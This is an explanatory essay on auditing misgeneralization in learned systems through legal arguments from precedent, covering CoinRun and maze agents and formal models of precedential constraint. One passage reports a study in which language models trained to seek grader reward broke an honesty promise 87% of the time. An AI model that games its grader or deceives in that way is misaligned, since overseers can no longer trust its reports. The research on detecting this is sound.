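# Arguments from precedent as an audit of what a learned system generalized

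## The question and the ideas it rests on

A machine-learning system learns from examples, such as chest X-rays with diagnoses, loan applications with a record of who repaid, or levels of a video game in which some moves earned points. Its designers hope it will learn the rule behind the examples, but a finite set of examples almost always fits more than one rule. Researchers call it misgeneralization when a system learns a rule or goal that fits the training examples but differs from the intended one on new cases.

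Common-law courts have long dealt with a related difficulty. English and American judges decide new disputes partly by looking at how earlier courts decided similar ones, and those decisions, too, usually fit more than one rule. Lawyers therefore argue about which past cases count and why. Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and law have built formal models of these arguments. Some now apply the models to learned systems, citing training examples as a lawyer would cite past decisions. It is an open question whether these explanations can expose a wrong rule or only make a decision look justified.

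### Rules that agree in training and part later

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem in general terms. Training searches a family of functions, each fixed by its parameters, for one that scores well on the training data. Suppose two parameter settings both score well but give different outputs on the data the system meets later. The training score does not distinguish them, so which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leaning towards some patterns over others) and on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a formal counterpart. Suppose two objectives share all their optimal policies in the training environments and diverge sharply elsewhere. Then a training process that may return any capable agent with good training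 results may return one that pursues the wrong objective.

The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, an arcade-style game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, the agent played well. When the experimenters then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

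Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, testing their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple script that only moved and jumped rightwards at random got it in 55.50%. Most of the agent's coins, then, were ones it happened to run into. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the remaining 3.63 points came from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they show it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

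"It runs to the end of the level" still fits several rules. The agent of Langosco and colleagues had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The experimenters then made the end wall permeable. The actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. So the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, while the designers had wanted the agent to pursue the coin. No training level distinguished these goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location, but the result with the permeable wall is evidence against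 that reading.

When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. But this remedy needs someone who knows which cases would separate the rules, and sometimes training may contain no such cases. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied language models that may have learned to do whatever the automatic grader scoring their answers rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this looks identical to doing what the developers intended. To tell the two apart, the team took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned copies on invented documents about what the grader rewards. A late version broke an explicit honesty promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and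 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

All these systems stayed competent, which distinguishes a wrong goal from an ordinary breakdown. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully around every obstacle. It could observe the penalties for doing so, but it kept collecting them and scored worse than if it had stood still.

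Langosco and colleagues turn the distinction into a calculation. They ask whether an observed path is more probable under a mixture of goal-directed agents or under a mixture of "devices", which are fixed mappings from observations to actions, without goals. If the path looks agent-like but earns low reward, they count it as goal misgeneralization. In a toy grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path towards a wrong goal came from an agent, and 0.0674 for the path of a policy that got lost. The distinction also matters for repair. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with an internal model of its surroundings. Improving that model would normally reduce the agent's mistakes, but if its estimate of reward is biased, the improvement makes it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

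Shah and colleagues require only that the system's behaviour in the new setting be consistent with some other goal, so talk of goals need not imply that anything inside the system resembles a desire. An agent's goal and a classifier's rule therefore raise the same problem. An agent maps observations to actions and a classifier maps inputs to labels, and in both cases two mappings can agree throughout training but differ in a new setting. Højmark and colleagues compare the CoinRun agent with a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. The parallel is limited because it is hard to tell whether a classifier's competence or its goal has failed. An audit can leave that undecided, because it looks in either system for the rationale, the rule or set of conditions that actually produces the decisions.

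### Precedents and training data

A precedent is an earlier court decision that has authority over later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that in the common law, a precedent has this authority even if the later court thinks it was wrongly decided, unless that court has the power to overrule it. The later court can either follow the precedent and reach the same outcome, or distinguish it by pointing to a difference that makes the new case weaker than the old one for the side relying on the precedent.

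The encyclopedia's example concerns a trustee who wrongly gives away property held for somebody else. The recipient has paid nothing, and the court orders the property returned. In a later dispute the recipient has again paid nothing, but has meanwhile used the property as security for a loan. The later court may rule that this recipient keeps it. Its freedom has limits, though. The new ruling must retain the conditions of the old one and add to them, and it must still produce the old result on the old facts. A feature already present in the first case cannot serve as the difference, because that would imply that the first court had decided wrongly. (Formal models call features that favour one side factors, and speak of a forced outcome where precedent leaves no room for a different one.)

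Prakken and Ratsma, in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, apply arguments from precedent to machine learning. They treat the training data as a case base of decided cases and each new input as a new dispute, called the focus case. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (2021) also treats a dataset as a set of cases, using "dataset" and "casebase" interchangeably. The underlying principle, according to *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025), is that similar cases deserve similar treatment, so past decisions stand unless the new case differs from them significantly.

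Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, extends the comparison to large language models and notes that past cases may support several extrapolations equally well, which is how the comparison bears on misgeneralization. In the standard legal illustration, somebody drank ginger beer from an opaque bottle, found a decomposing snail in it and fell ill, and the court held the manufacturer liable although the two had no contract. The result fits a rule about beverages, consumables, articles for human use, or anything that can injure people if carelessly made. Langosco and colleagues produced much the same puzzle in a maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether the agent misgeneralized depends on whether the designers wanted it to reach lines or yellow things, and the training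 cases fit both goals.

A legal judgment normally sets out the facts, the legal issue, the reasoning, the ruling and the result, and later readers use the reasoning to decide how broadly to apply the ruling. A typical training example contains only the facts and the result, so anyone who cites it as a precedent has to supply the rest, starting with which features matter and which result each one favors. The comparison is also loose because a court that ignores a binding precedent makes a legal error, whereas nothing obliges a neural network to treat its training examples as authorities.

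### Defending a decision and explaining it

A judge's published reasons for a decision may differ from what caused the judge to reach it. *Argumentation and explanation in the law* (Rotolo and Sartor, 2023) discusses the 2022 *Dobbs* decision, in which the US Supreme Court held that there is no constitutional right to abortion. The majority justified the decision with doctrines about interpreting the constitution and dividing power between the states and the federal government. A causal explanation might instead mention the judges' political and religious convictions. Someone could accept the causal explanation and still think the legal argument sound, or reject both.

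The same gap between justification and explanation exists for machine decisions. A justification is an argument that a decision can be defended, whether or not it describes how the decision came about. A faithful explanation describes what caused the model's decision. In a system that reasons with explicit rules, the two can largely coincide because the justification can reuse the system's own inference steps. Rotolo and Sartor observe that for an opaque learned model, someone has to construct the justification separately.

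Prakken and Ratsma's method uses the training data and the model's outputs, but never the model's inner workings, and they concede that the resulting explanation can "fully deviate" from how the model works. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a separate explainer must be worse than the model it explains, since otherwise it could replace the model, and that high-stakes decisions therefore call for models people can read directly. Prakken and Ratsma reply that their method shows under which assumptions the training cases would support the prediction the model already made, and does not make rival predictions.

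That reply fairly describes both the use of a justification and its weakness as an audit. If the necessary assumptions look absurd, a reader has grounds to criticise the model. If the training cases easily support the output, the reader learns little about its cause. For example, a level with the coin at the far right is as good a precedent for an agent that pursues the coin as for one that merely runs right. Data attribution methods address the cause by estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. One of the main tools, the influence function, approximates how a prediction would change if one example had less weight. But an influential example has many features, and its influence does not show which of them affected the behaviour.

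Precedent arguments are also local explanations, since each explains a single decision. Misgeneralization is a property of the whole model, which a global explanation would describe. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree, which serves as a global explanation. The agent was trained in a grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task, and the agent got stuck when the experimenters moved the goal or the lava. By the standard of Shah and colleagues, getting stuck looks closer to lost competence than to a wrong goal, but the tree revealed the flaw either way. Someone with only local explanations would have to collect many of them and look for the pattern.

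### What an audit might deliver

At a minimum, an audit should warn that something is wrong. An auditor who has levels with the coin moved can see the agent fail by running it on them, and doesn't need explanations for that. Explanations would be useful when the auditor has only data resembling the training set, on which the wrong rule performs perfectly. The audit must also give no warning for sound models, or its warnings carry no information.

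An audit is more useful if it identifies which feature the system got wrong. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) revisits a 1993 experiment in which neural networks learned from artificial records who qualifies for a welfare benefit under six conditions. The networks scored above 98% without properly learning two of the six, because four of the conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of the records. The paper builds test sets in which every condition but one is satisfied, so that failure on a set identifies the condition the network missed. This method requires the tester to know the correct rule.

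Naming the feature is harder without that knowledge. Langosco and colleagues mapped the pixels that most affected the critic's estimate. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, and the team could not rule out from the maps alone that the coin mattered somewhat. The comparison of images with and without a coin was more conclusive. Once the candidate rules are known, a correction can take little effort. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm to propose two possible goals and had a human choose between two pictures. After further training with the chosen goal, their agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

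The most demanding result is a prediction of behaviour on new cases. Knowing that the CoinRun agent disregards the coin is not enough to predict whether it will stop at the wall. Brown and Young (2026) aim for such predictions in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to pursue a coloured shape in a maze, or two such shapes one after the other, and then offered them pairs of objects in 276 environments, including colours and shapes absent from training. The agents' preferences were coherent enough that scores fitted to an agent's choices on some pairs predicted its more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs held back. Predicting choices from the training history alone is harder. To do this, they simulate how a few variables behind the agent's preferences change during training, and they report strong accuracy even on new kinds of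 training sequence.

In their mazes, shape tended to outweigh colour, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines preferred colour to shape. Both teams trained image-processing networks with the same learning algorithm, yet their agents resolved the same sort of ambiguity in opposite ways. Predicting which feature an agent will prefer therefore requires some evidence about the learner, not only the training cases.

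## How legal arguments from precedent are modelled

An argument from precedent requires people to supply a set of decided cases and a list of the features that matter in them. Researchers in AI and law have studied what one can argue from these materials for about forty years. Their first programs imitated the moves lawyers make when they dispute the relevance of a case. Researchers later studied the narrower logical question of which new decisions the old ones permit. The method that Prakken and Ratsma apply to machine decisions draws on both lines of work.

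### HYPO and CATO

In 1987, Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented HYPO, the program that set the pattern for later ones. It dealt with US trade-secrets law, in which one company (the plaintiff) accuses another (the defendant) of misusing its confidential information. Van Woerkom (2025) points out in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* that trade secrets are hard to define exactly. Lawyers therefore argue from considerations that strengthen or weaken the plaintiff's claim, such as how widely outsiders knew the information and how much its owner spent developing it.

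HYPO could build a three-step argument for either party. The first party cites a precedent that its side won and that shares with the current case at least one feature favouring that side. The opponent distinguishes the precedent or cites a counterexample, which is a precedent with the opposite outcome. The first party then replies, for instance by distinguishing the counterexample.

Vincent Aleven built CATO in the 1990s to teach this kind of reasoning to law students. According to Bench-Capon (2024), in *Intermediate factors and precedential constraint*, the early HYPO papers described cases by dimensions with ordered values, while CATO used only yes-or-no factors. CATO's main addition was a hierarchy that connects these base-level factors to more abstract ones, and those to the legal issues a court has to settle. For example, if the plaintiff revealed product information while negotiating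 with the defendant, this counts against the abstract factor that the plaintiff guarded the secret in its dealings with the defendant. That factor supports a broader one, that the plaintiff made efforts to keep the information secret, which bears on whether the information is a trade secret.

The hierarchy lets the parties argue about whether a difference between cases matters. If the defendant in the precedent deceived the plaintiff and the defendant in the new case bribed one of the plaintiff's employees, the plaintiff can downplay the difference, since both are questionable ways of getting information. A party can also emphasize a difference by tying it to an abstract factor that only one of the cases has. For example, a plaintiff that took security measures can argue that they show an effort to protect its secret, and that the plaintiff in an unfavourable precedent made no such effort.

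### When a precedent forces an outcome

HYPO and CATO produce arguments for both parties without settling who should win. Models of precedential constraint can settle some cases. They start from the principle that if one side won a past case, the same side should win a new case whose facts are at least as strong for it. Lawyers call this a fortiori reasoning. The standard formal version is the result model, which the philosopher John Horty set out in the 2000s.

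The model takes two lists of factors, one favouring each side. A fact situation X is the set of factors present in a case. For a side s, let pro(X, s) be the factors in X that favour s, and con(X, s) the factors in X that favour the opponent. Then Y is at least as strong for s as X, written X ≤ₛ Y, if and only if

pro(X, s) ⊆ pro(Y, s) and con(Y, s) ⊆ con(X, s).

X ≤ₛ Y means that Y has every factor for s that X has, and no factor against s that X lacks. A case base forces outcome s in a new fact situation F if it contains a case with facts X that s won, and X ≤ₛ F. It is inconsistent if it contains a case with facts X that s won and a case with facts Y that the opponent won, and X ≤ₛ Y, because the first case then forces outcome s in the second, which the opponent won.

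The model compares two cases only when all their relevant differences point the same way, so it restricts how a judge may weigh factors without measuring how much any factor weighs. It also assumes that precedent has authority, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on the rational basis for arguments from precedent, or even on whether they have one. Van Woerkom proves that adding cases never undoes a forced outcome, so a mistaken decision keeps its force no matter how many sound decisions are added.

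### A trade-secrets dispute

Prakken and Ratsma illustrate the model with two precedents, c1 and c2, and a focus case, F1. For now only the yes-or-no entries in the table matter.

| Factor | Favours | c1 (plaintiff won) | c2 (defendant won) | F1 (focus case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant deceived the plaintiff | plaintiff | yes | no | no |
| Defendant bribed an employee of the plaintiff | plaintiff | no | yes | yes |
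| Plaintiff took security measures | plaintiff | yes (restricted entry by visitors) | no (minimal) | yes (controlled access to premises) |
| Information was obtainable elsewhere | defendant | yes | yes | no |
| Product could be reverse-engineered | defendant | no | no | yes |
| Plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders | defendant | yes (20 people) | yes (5 people) | yes (10 people) |

The plaintiff can win on the strength of c1 only if F1 is at least as strong for the plaintiff as c1 was. It is not, because in F1 nobody deceived the plaintiff and the product could be reverse-engineered. The bribery and the lack of another source for the information also distinguish F1 from c1, but both help the plaintiff, so the defendant gains nothing by raising them. The defendant would like to rely on c2, but F1 is weaker for the defendant in that the plaintiff took security measures and the information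 was not obtainable elsewhere. The reverse-engineering is also new, but it helps the defendant and so does not weaken the comparison. Neither precedent therefore forces its outcome on F1.

Listing relevant differences in this way gives a general test, which Prakken (2021) worked out for both factors and dimensions in *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint*. An outcome is forced exactly when some precedent with that outcome has no relevant differences from the focus case. Prakken and Ratsma prove that when precedents with opposite outcomes both have relevant differences from the focus case, neither list of differences contains the other, so checking whether one list contains the other cannot show which precedent is closer in the remaining cases. In the example, the two lists have no factor in common.

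Suppose F1 nevertheless went to the plaintiff. To defend this by citing c1, the plaintiff has to downplay both differences. Bribery can be substituted for deceit. The possibility of reverse-engineering can be substituted for the availability of the information elsewhere, since outsiders could have got it either way. With both substitutions, c1 has exactly the same factors as F1 and would force the outcome. The plaintiff could also try compensation, arguing for example that the lack of another source makes up for the missing deceit. Prakken and Ratsma arrange these moves as an argument game between two players. But the bare model has no information about whether bribery is as bad as deceit, so the argument depends on assuming that it is.

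### Recording the court's reason

Horty's reason model uses the explanations that judges usually give for their decisions. In this model, a case consists of the facts, the outcome and a reason, which is a subset of the winner's factors that the court considered sufficient to outweigh all the loser's factors. Each precedent therefore ranks some reasons above others. A later court may decide either way as long as the resulting ranking does not place one reason both above and below another. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty presents two apparently different models of constraint, proves them equivalent and recommends thinking of courts as building up such a ranking instead of making and modifying rules.

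The reason model can constrain more cases than the result model. Suppose the court in c1 found the plaintiff's security measures a sufficient reason by themselves, and consider a variant of F1 in which the product could not be reverse-engineered. Under the result model, this variant is open because it still lacks the deceit in c1. Under the reason model, the plaintiff must win, because the deceit played no part in the c1 decision and the variant contains nothing for the defendant that the measures did not already outweigh there. F1 remains open under both models, since no court has yet weighed those measures against reverse-engineering.

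Van Woerkom shows that the two models are closely related. If we remove from each precedent any factors favouring the winner that the court did not rely on, the result model's consistency test gives the same verdict as the reason model. For machine learning, the choice between them is mostly practical. Training examples lack stated reasons, and van Woerkom considers the result model easier to apply to AI for purposes such as explaining a system's decisions.

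### Features that come in degrees

Most data contain quantities such as ages and amounts, so the definitions have to cover dimensions. Horty's extension orders the values of each dimension by how good they are for each side, and the defendant's ordering is the reverse of the plaintiff's. A precedent won by side s forces a decision for s in a new case if the new case is at least as good for s on every dimension. The orderings only rank values against each other, so no single value has to favour either side.

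The details in brackets in the table show what this changes. Prakken and Ratsma rank security measures from weakest to strongest as minimal measures, controlled access to the premises, restricted entry by visitors, and restricted entry by employees. They also count the people to whom the plaintiff disclosed the secret. The plaintiffs in c1 and F1 both took measures, so a yes-or-no factor showed no difference between them. Treated as a dimension, the measures become a third relevant difference from c1, because the plaintiff in F1 only controlled access, which is the weaker measure. The disclosures do not weaken the comparison with c1, because the plaintiff in F1 told 10 people rather than 20, which is better for the plaintiff. Neither outcome is forced, as before, but the defendant has gained an argument only because the same facts were described in more detail.

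Extending the reason model to dimensions was harder. Bench-Capon recounts that in Horty's first attempt, from 2019, the reason model became equivalent to the result model, and that Horty revised the account in 2021 to avoid this.

### Hard cases and landmarks

A focus case is hard here if precedent forces neither outcome or forces both. Van Woerkom gives a small invented example in which a court judges people's risk of reoffending from two dimensions, age and number of earlier offences. Being younger and having more earlier offences both point towards high risk.

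| Age | Earlier offences | Decision | Landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | low risk | yes |
| 35 | 5 | low risk | yes |
| 45 | 4 | low risk | no |
| 30 | 2 | high risk | yes |
| 35 | 7 | high risk | no |
| 40 | 3 | high risk | yes |

A 45-year-old with 7 earlier offences is a hard case because nobody that old was judged high risk and nobody with that many offences was judged low risk, so no precedent forces either outcome. A 38-year-old with 4 offences is hard because the precedents force both outcomes. This person is younger and has more offences than the 40-year-old in the last row, who was judged high risk, but is older and has fewer offences than the 35-year-old in the second row, who was judged low risk. Those two earlier decisions contradict each other. When every precedent is fully described, only an inconsistent case base can force both outcomes.

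The first kind can be impossible to eliminate. Van Woerkom proves that no finite case base for these two dimensions settles every possible case. If someone is older than everybody judged high risk and has more offences than anybody judged low risk, no precedent with either outcome applies. Adding more decisions changes which cases are unsettled, but some always remain.

Legal philosophers used the term "hard case" differently. H. L. A. Hart held that rules have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of doubt. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but may or may not cover roller skates. Hart thought judges have to exercise discretion in the penumbra. Ronald Dworkin called a case hard when no settled rule decides it, but denied that the judge is then free to choose. One party may still have a right to win, and the judge has to determine which one by working out the principles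 that best justify the existing law.

Hart and Dworkin were both concerned with what the law as a whole settles, whereas the result model uses only the listed features of the listed cases. Many disputes that a lawyer would find easy therefore count as hard under the model. F1 would remain unforced even if every judge in the country agreed that bribery is as bad as deceit and that reverse-engineering is no worse than availability elsewhere. The model also leaves open whether an unforced case has a right answer. Horty (2025) describes a doctrine under which earlier decisions constrain courts but leave them free to address new situations creatively. This is closer to Hart's view, although the arguments lawyers use to downplay differences look more like Dworkin's search for principles.

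A landmark is a case whose outcome no other case in the case base forces. In the table, the 45-year-old with 4 offences is not a landmark, because the decision about the 35-year-old with 5 offences forces a judgment of low risk. Van Woerkom proves that the landmarks alone force exactly the same outcomes as the whole case base. Some datasets with thousands of cases have only a few dozen landmarks, which is why researchers have tried to read a system's rules off them. But a landmark is not necessarily a sound decision. Both of the contradictory decisions in the table are landmarks, and a single wrong label can easily become one, because there may be no case with the same outcome strong enough to force it.

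### When features do not behave as the models assume

The models assume that somebody knows which way each feature points. In medicine, both low and high blood pressure may point to a disease while normal pressure points away from it, and Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that their orderings cannot represent this. One remedy is to replace the measurement with separate factors for low and high pressure. Bench-Capon generally prefers to turn dimensions into factors in this way. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025), in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, object that somebody then has to choose cut-off points, which are not always easy to identify.

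A feature can also favour opposite outcomes through different intermediate questions. Van Woerkom describes a judge setting bail, the sum a defendant deposits as a guarantee of appearing at trial. Older defendants are less likely to reoffend, but suppose they are more likely to flee. Age then has a consistent direction for each risk, but not for the bail decision. A hierarchical model can represent this by applying the a fortiori principle separately at each step.

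In such a model, several precedents can combine. One case may force the conclusion that a defendant is a low risk, and a second may force a grant of bail to low-risk defendants. The first case can contribute even if its judge refused bail, because only its finding about risk matters. With dimensions, precedents can also confine an answer to a range. In van Woerkom's example, a 30-year-old woman with one earlier offence received a risk score of 5, and a 20-year-old man with four earlier offences received an 8. A 25-year-old woman with two must then score between 5 and 8. Together with two earlier bail decisions, this range puts her bail between $2,500 and $20,000, even though no one has yet given her an exact score.

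Features are also assumed to act independently, so a reason for one side remains a reason for that side whatever else is true. In a well-known counterexample from Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but together they are a reason to go. Under the result model, however, a decision to stay in because of rain forces the same decision when it is both rainy and hot. Prakken and Ratsma warn that their method may therefore be less suitable for explaining non-linear models, in which the effect of one input depends on others. This is a considerable restriction because neural networks are non-linear.

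### The dispute over intermediate factors

Hierarchies raise a separate difficulty, which researchers have debated since 2023 using the example of a family with two children. Max folded his clothes but was inattentive in class, and his mother let him have ice cream. Emma made her bed but interrupted her teacher. Folding clothes and making the bed both count as tidying one's room, which counts as behaving well at home. Inattention and interrupting both count as misbehaving at school. The debate is over whether the decision about Max forces the parents to give Emma ice cream.

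The mother's decision binds Emma's father if it means that good behaviour at home outweighs bad behaviour at school, but Bench-Capon considers that reading far too broad. On a narrower reading, the mother decided only that folding clothes outweighs inattention, and Emma's case involves neither factor. Her father may reasonably think that disrupting a whole class is worse than not paying attention. Bench-Capon argues that different base-level factors can establish the same intermediate factor with different strengths. One could therefore trust the general rule only after testing every combination of home and school behaviour, and by then the base-level precedents would already cover every case. Bench-Capon concludes that only base-level factors should constrain decisions, while intermediate factors help to explain them.

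Prakken and van Woerkom replied in December 2025 that even the hierarchical model with plain factors does not necessarily force a decision for Emma. If nobody has yet recorded that she tidied her room, the comparison with Max moves down the hierarchy to whether she folded her clothes, which she did not. The result is different if the parents have already accepted that she tidied her room. Prakken and van Woerkom's main proposal is to treat the intermediate factors as dimensions. They give Max a 2 for behaviour at home and a 3 for behaviour at school. Emma gets a 3 at home, because making a bed tidies a room more than folding clothes does, and her school score is still undecided. To force a decision in her favour, the precedent would have to guarantee her at least a 3 at school too. It cannot, because she interrupted her teacher and Max did not. If she had merely been inattentive, the precedent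 would have forced the decision.

This answers the example and keeps intermediate factors, but somebody has to assign the scores. Prakken and van Woerkom also reply that the same criticism applies to the flat model Bench-Capon favours, because base-level factors vary in strength too. A child, for example, can be more or less inattentive. They say they lack the expertise to judge whether existing common law works as their model does, but they defend the model as a description of rational decision-making wherever people regard intermediate concepts as relevant.

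Canavotto and Horty had already defended hierarchies in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (2023), and their exchange with Bench-Capon also concerns factors that depend on one another. On another day, Emma folds her clothes, interrupts her teacher and hands in her homework, and she gets ice cream. Canavotto and Horty regard the folded clothes as the reason and the homework as an "enabler", which lets the reason take effect but would not earn a treat by itself. Without a distinction like this, the decision would seem to establish that folded clothes outweigh an interruption even when a child has done no homework. Bench-Capon answers that "if homework, then clothes justify ice cream" is logically equivalent to "homework and clothes together justify ice cream", so the reason can simply include both. The result model does this automatically, because it requires a later case to match all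 of the winner's factors.

### Precedents that conflict

Horty's models assume a consistent case base, but real courts' decisions are not always consistent. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give a small example from trade-secrets law. The plaintiff won the first case, in which the plaintiff had taken security measures but had disclosed the secret, and the product could be reverse-engineered. The defendant won the second, in which the plaintiff had taken security measures, the defendant had used deceit and the product could be reverse-engineered. The second case was stronger for the plaintiff, so the decisions are inconsistent. Together they force both outcomes in a third case with all four factors.

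Their solution uses information that the factors leave out. In common-law systems, the more recent decision of the higher court should prevail. They also exclude a precedent if the court that issued it has no authority over the present one, or if a court with the power to overrule it has since done so. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024), an earlier paper by the same team, also sets aside decisions made *per incuriam*, that is, in ignorance of a binding precedent, and works out when these principles lead to a single answer. This solution suits datasets less well than courts, because training examples may have dates but rarely have anything like a hierarchy of courts, and a newer label is not necessarily better.

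Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* generalizes the reason model so that it no longer assumes that the case base is consistent. Van Woerkom treats consistency as a matter of degree and measures it as the share of cases that do not conflict with any other.

Incomplete records can hide a conflict between decisions. If a court never established whether a defendant was married, van Woerkom's version of the result model ignores marriage when applying that decision to other cases. Suppose one court knows only that factor p favours the plaintiff and factor r favours the defendant, and it decides for the plaintiff. Another court knows only that factor q favours the plaintiff and factor s favours the defendant, and it decides for the defendant. These decisions don't contradict each other, but the model will force both outcomes in the first case where all four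 factors are present. Van Woerkom calls this an "inconsistency waiting to happen".

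## What the theory allows when training data are the precedents

Prakken and Ratsma turn the lawyers' moves and the result model into a method for defending a classifier's outputs. The method needs the training data, the classifier's outputs, and a list of the input features with the direction in which each one points. The players argue over whether the training cases support the decision the classifier has already made in the focus case, whereas the parties in HYPO argue over an undecided dispute. Later papers call the method a fortiori case-based argumentation, or AF-CBA.

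### The moves of the game

The proponent defends the classifier's output and the opponent attacks it. For example, a classifier might decide F1 for the plaintiff. F1 is the trade-secrets dispute that neither c1 nor c2 settles, with security measures and disclosures treated as dimensions.

The proponent opens by citing a best precedent. A best precedent has the same outcome as F1, and no other case with that outcome has only some of the same relevant differences from F1. It must also be citable, meaning that F1 is at least as favourable to the outcome as the precedent on at least one feature. The plaintiff won only c1, so the proponent cites c1.

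The opponent can distinguish c1 with a move called *Worse*, which lists every feature on which F1 is weaker for the plaintiff (here the deceit, the security measures and the reverse-engineering). The opponent can instead cite a counterexample, unless its differences from F1 include all of c1's and more. c2's differences do not, so the opponent may cite it.

The proponent answers *Worse* with *Compensates*, naming features on which F1 is better for the plaintiff than c1 and claiming that they make up for the weaker ones. Here the proponent can name the bribery, the smaller number of disclosures and the lack of another source for the information. The version of the game for yes-or-no factors has more specific replies, such as substituting bribery for deceit, but the version for dimensions uses this one move in place of them all.

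The proponent answers the counterexample, c2, with *Transformed*. Neither precedent's list of differences contains the other's, so c1 and c2 attack each other. The proponent cannot use c1 against c2, because it may only make attacks that the target does not return. The compensation in effect replaces c1's values on the three weaker features with those of F1. The edited precedent has no relevant differences from F1 and would force a win for the plaintiff, so c2 no longer works as a counterexample. The opponent has no reply to *Compensates* or *Transformed*, and loses.

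AF-CBA shows the user a winning strategy, a tree containing the opening citation, every attack the opponent could make on it, and a successful answer to each. The rules come from a theory by Phan Minh Dung in which whether an argument is acceptable depends only on which arguments attack which. The proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the cited precedent belongs to a set of arguments called the "grounded extension". This set starts with every argument that nothing attacks, then repeatedly adds every argument that its members defend until it stops growing.

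In a large dataset, many cases can tie as best precedents, so choosing one is somewhat arbitrary. To narrow the choice, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, in *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, count the features on which the focus case is weaker than the precedent and break ties by counting the features on which the two cases are identical. On three datasets, this cut the average number of best precedents from 76–106 to 2–6.

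### Why the proponent always wins

The same two precedents can justify either output. If the classifier had decided F1 for the defendant, the proponent would have won that game too. The proponent would cite c2 and admit that F1 is weaker for the defendant in two respects, because the plaintiff took better security measures and the information had no other source. The proponent would then argue that the reverse-engineering and the larger number of disclosures make up for this. If the opponent cited c1, the proponent would transform c2.

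Prakken and Ratsma prove that, as long as the case base contains a citable precedent for the output, the proponent has a winning strategy starting from any best citable precedent. The proof relies on a permissive rule that the set of compensating features may be empty, so the proponent can declare that the differences do not matter and offer nothing to offset them. This works even when another precedent forces the opposite outcome. Accepting the edited precedent would then make the case base inconsistent, and Prakken and Ratsma admit that the justification is weak, though the user at least learns of the contradiction.

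A citable precedent is rarely hard to find, since one sufficiently favourable feature is enough. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that a precedent gives the proponent a winning strategy if and only if it already forces the output or the rules permit the compensation it needs. Citing counterexamples and transforming precedents therefore never changes who wins. They also point out that the original experiments permitted every compensation, so finding a justification there amounted to finding a best citable precedent.

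A win alone is therefore no evidence that the model reasons well. Prakken and Ratsma concede that it is also no evidence of how the model reasons. Van Woerkom and colleagues warn that a justification "runs a high risk of becoming a rationalization" if the feature directions, permitted compensations and choice of precedents do not reflect the model's real reasons.

The game does, however, support Prakken and Ratsma's reply to Rudin, because it identifies the assumptions that a prediction needs. If a precedent forces the output, the proponent needs no assumptions. If precedent forces neither outcome, the compensations are the assumptions under which the cited case would force the output. If precedent forces the opposite outcome, the user learns that the output contradicts an earlier decision. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and the proponent can defend the refusal only by assuming that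 a much higher income makes no difference. A loan officer can then object to that assumption. In Prakken and Ratsma's tests, wrong predictions needed such assumptions more often than correct ones.

This is a reasonable defence, but it relies on the user knowing enough about the subject to recognise a bad assumption. The assumption also depends on the precedent. One best precedent may require the user to accept that income does not matter, and another that past defaults do not matter, so the user's judgement of the model may depend on which argument they see. The assumption is enough to reconcile the output with the precedent, but no one has shown that the model relied on it, and the model may have produced the output for another reason.

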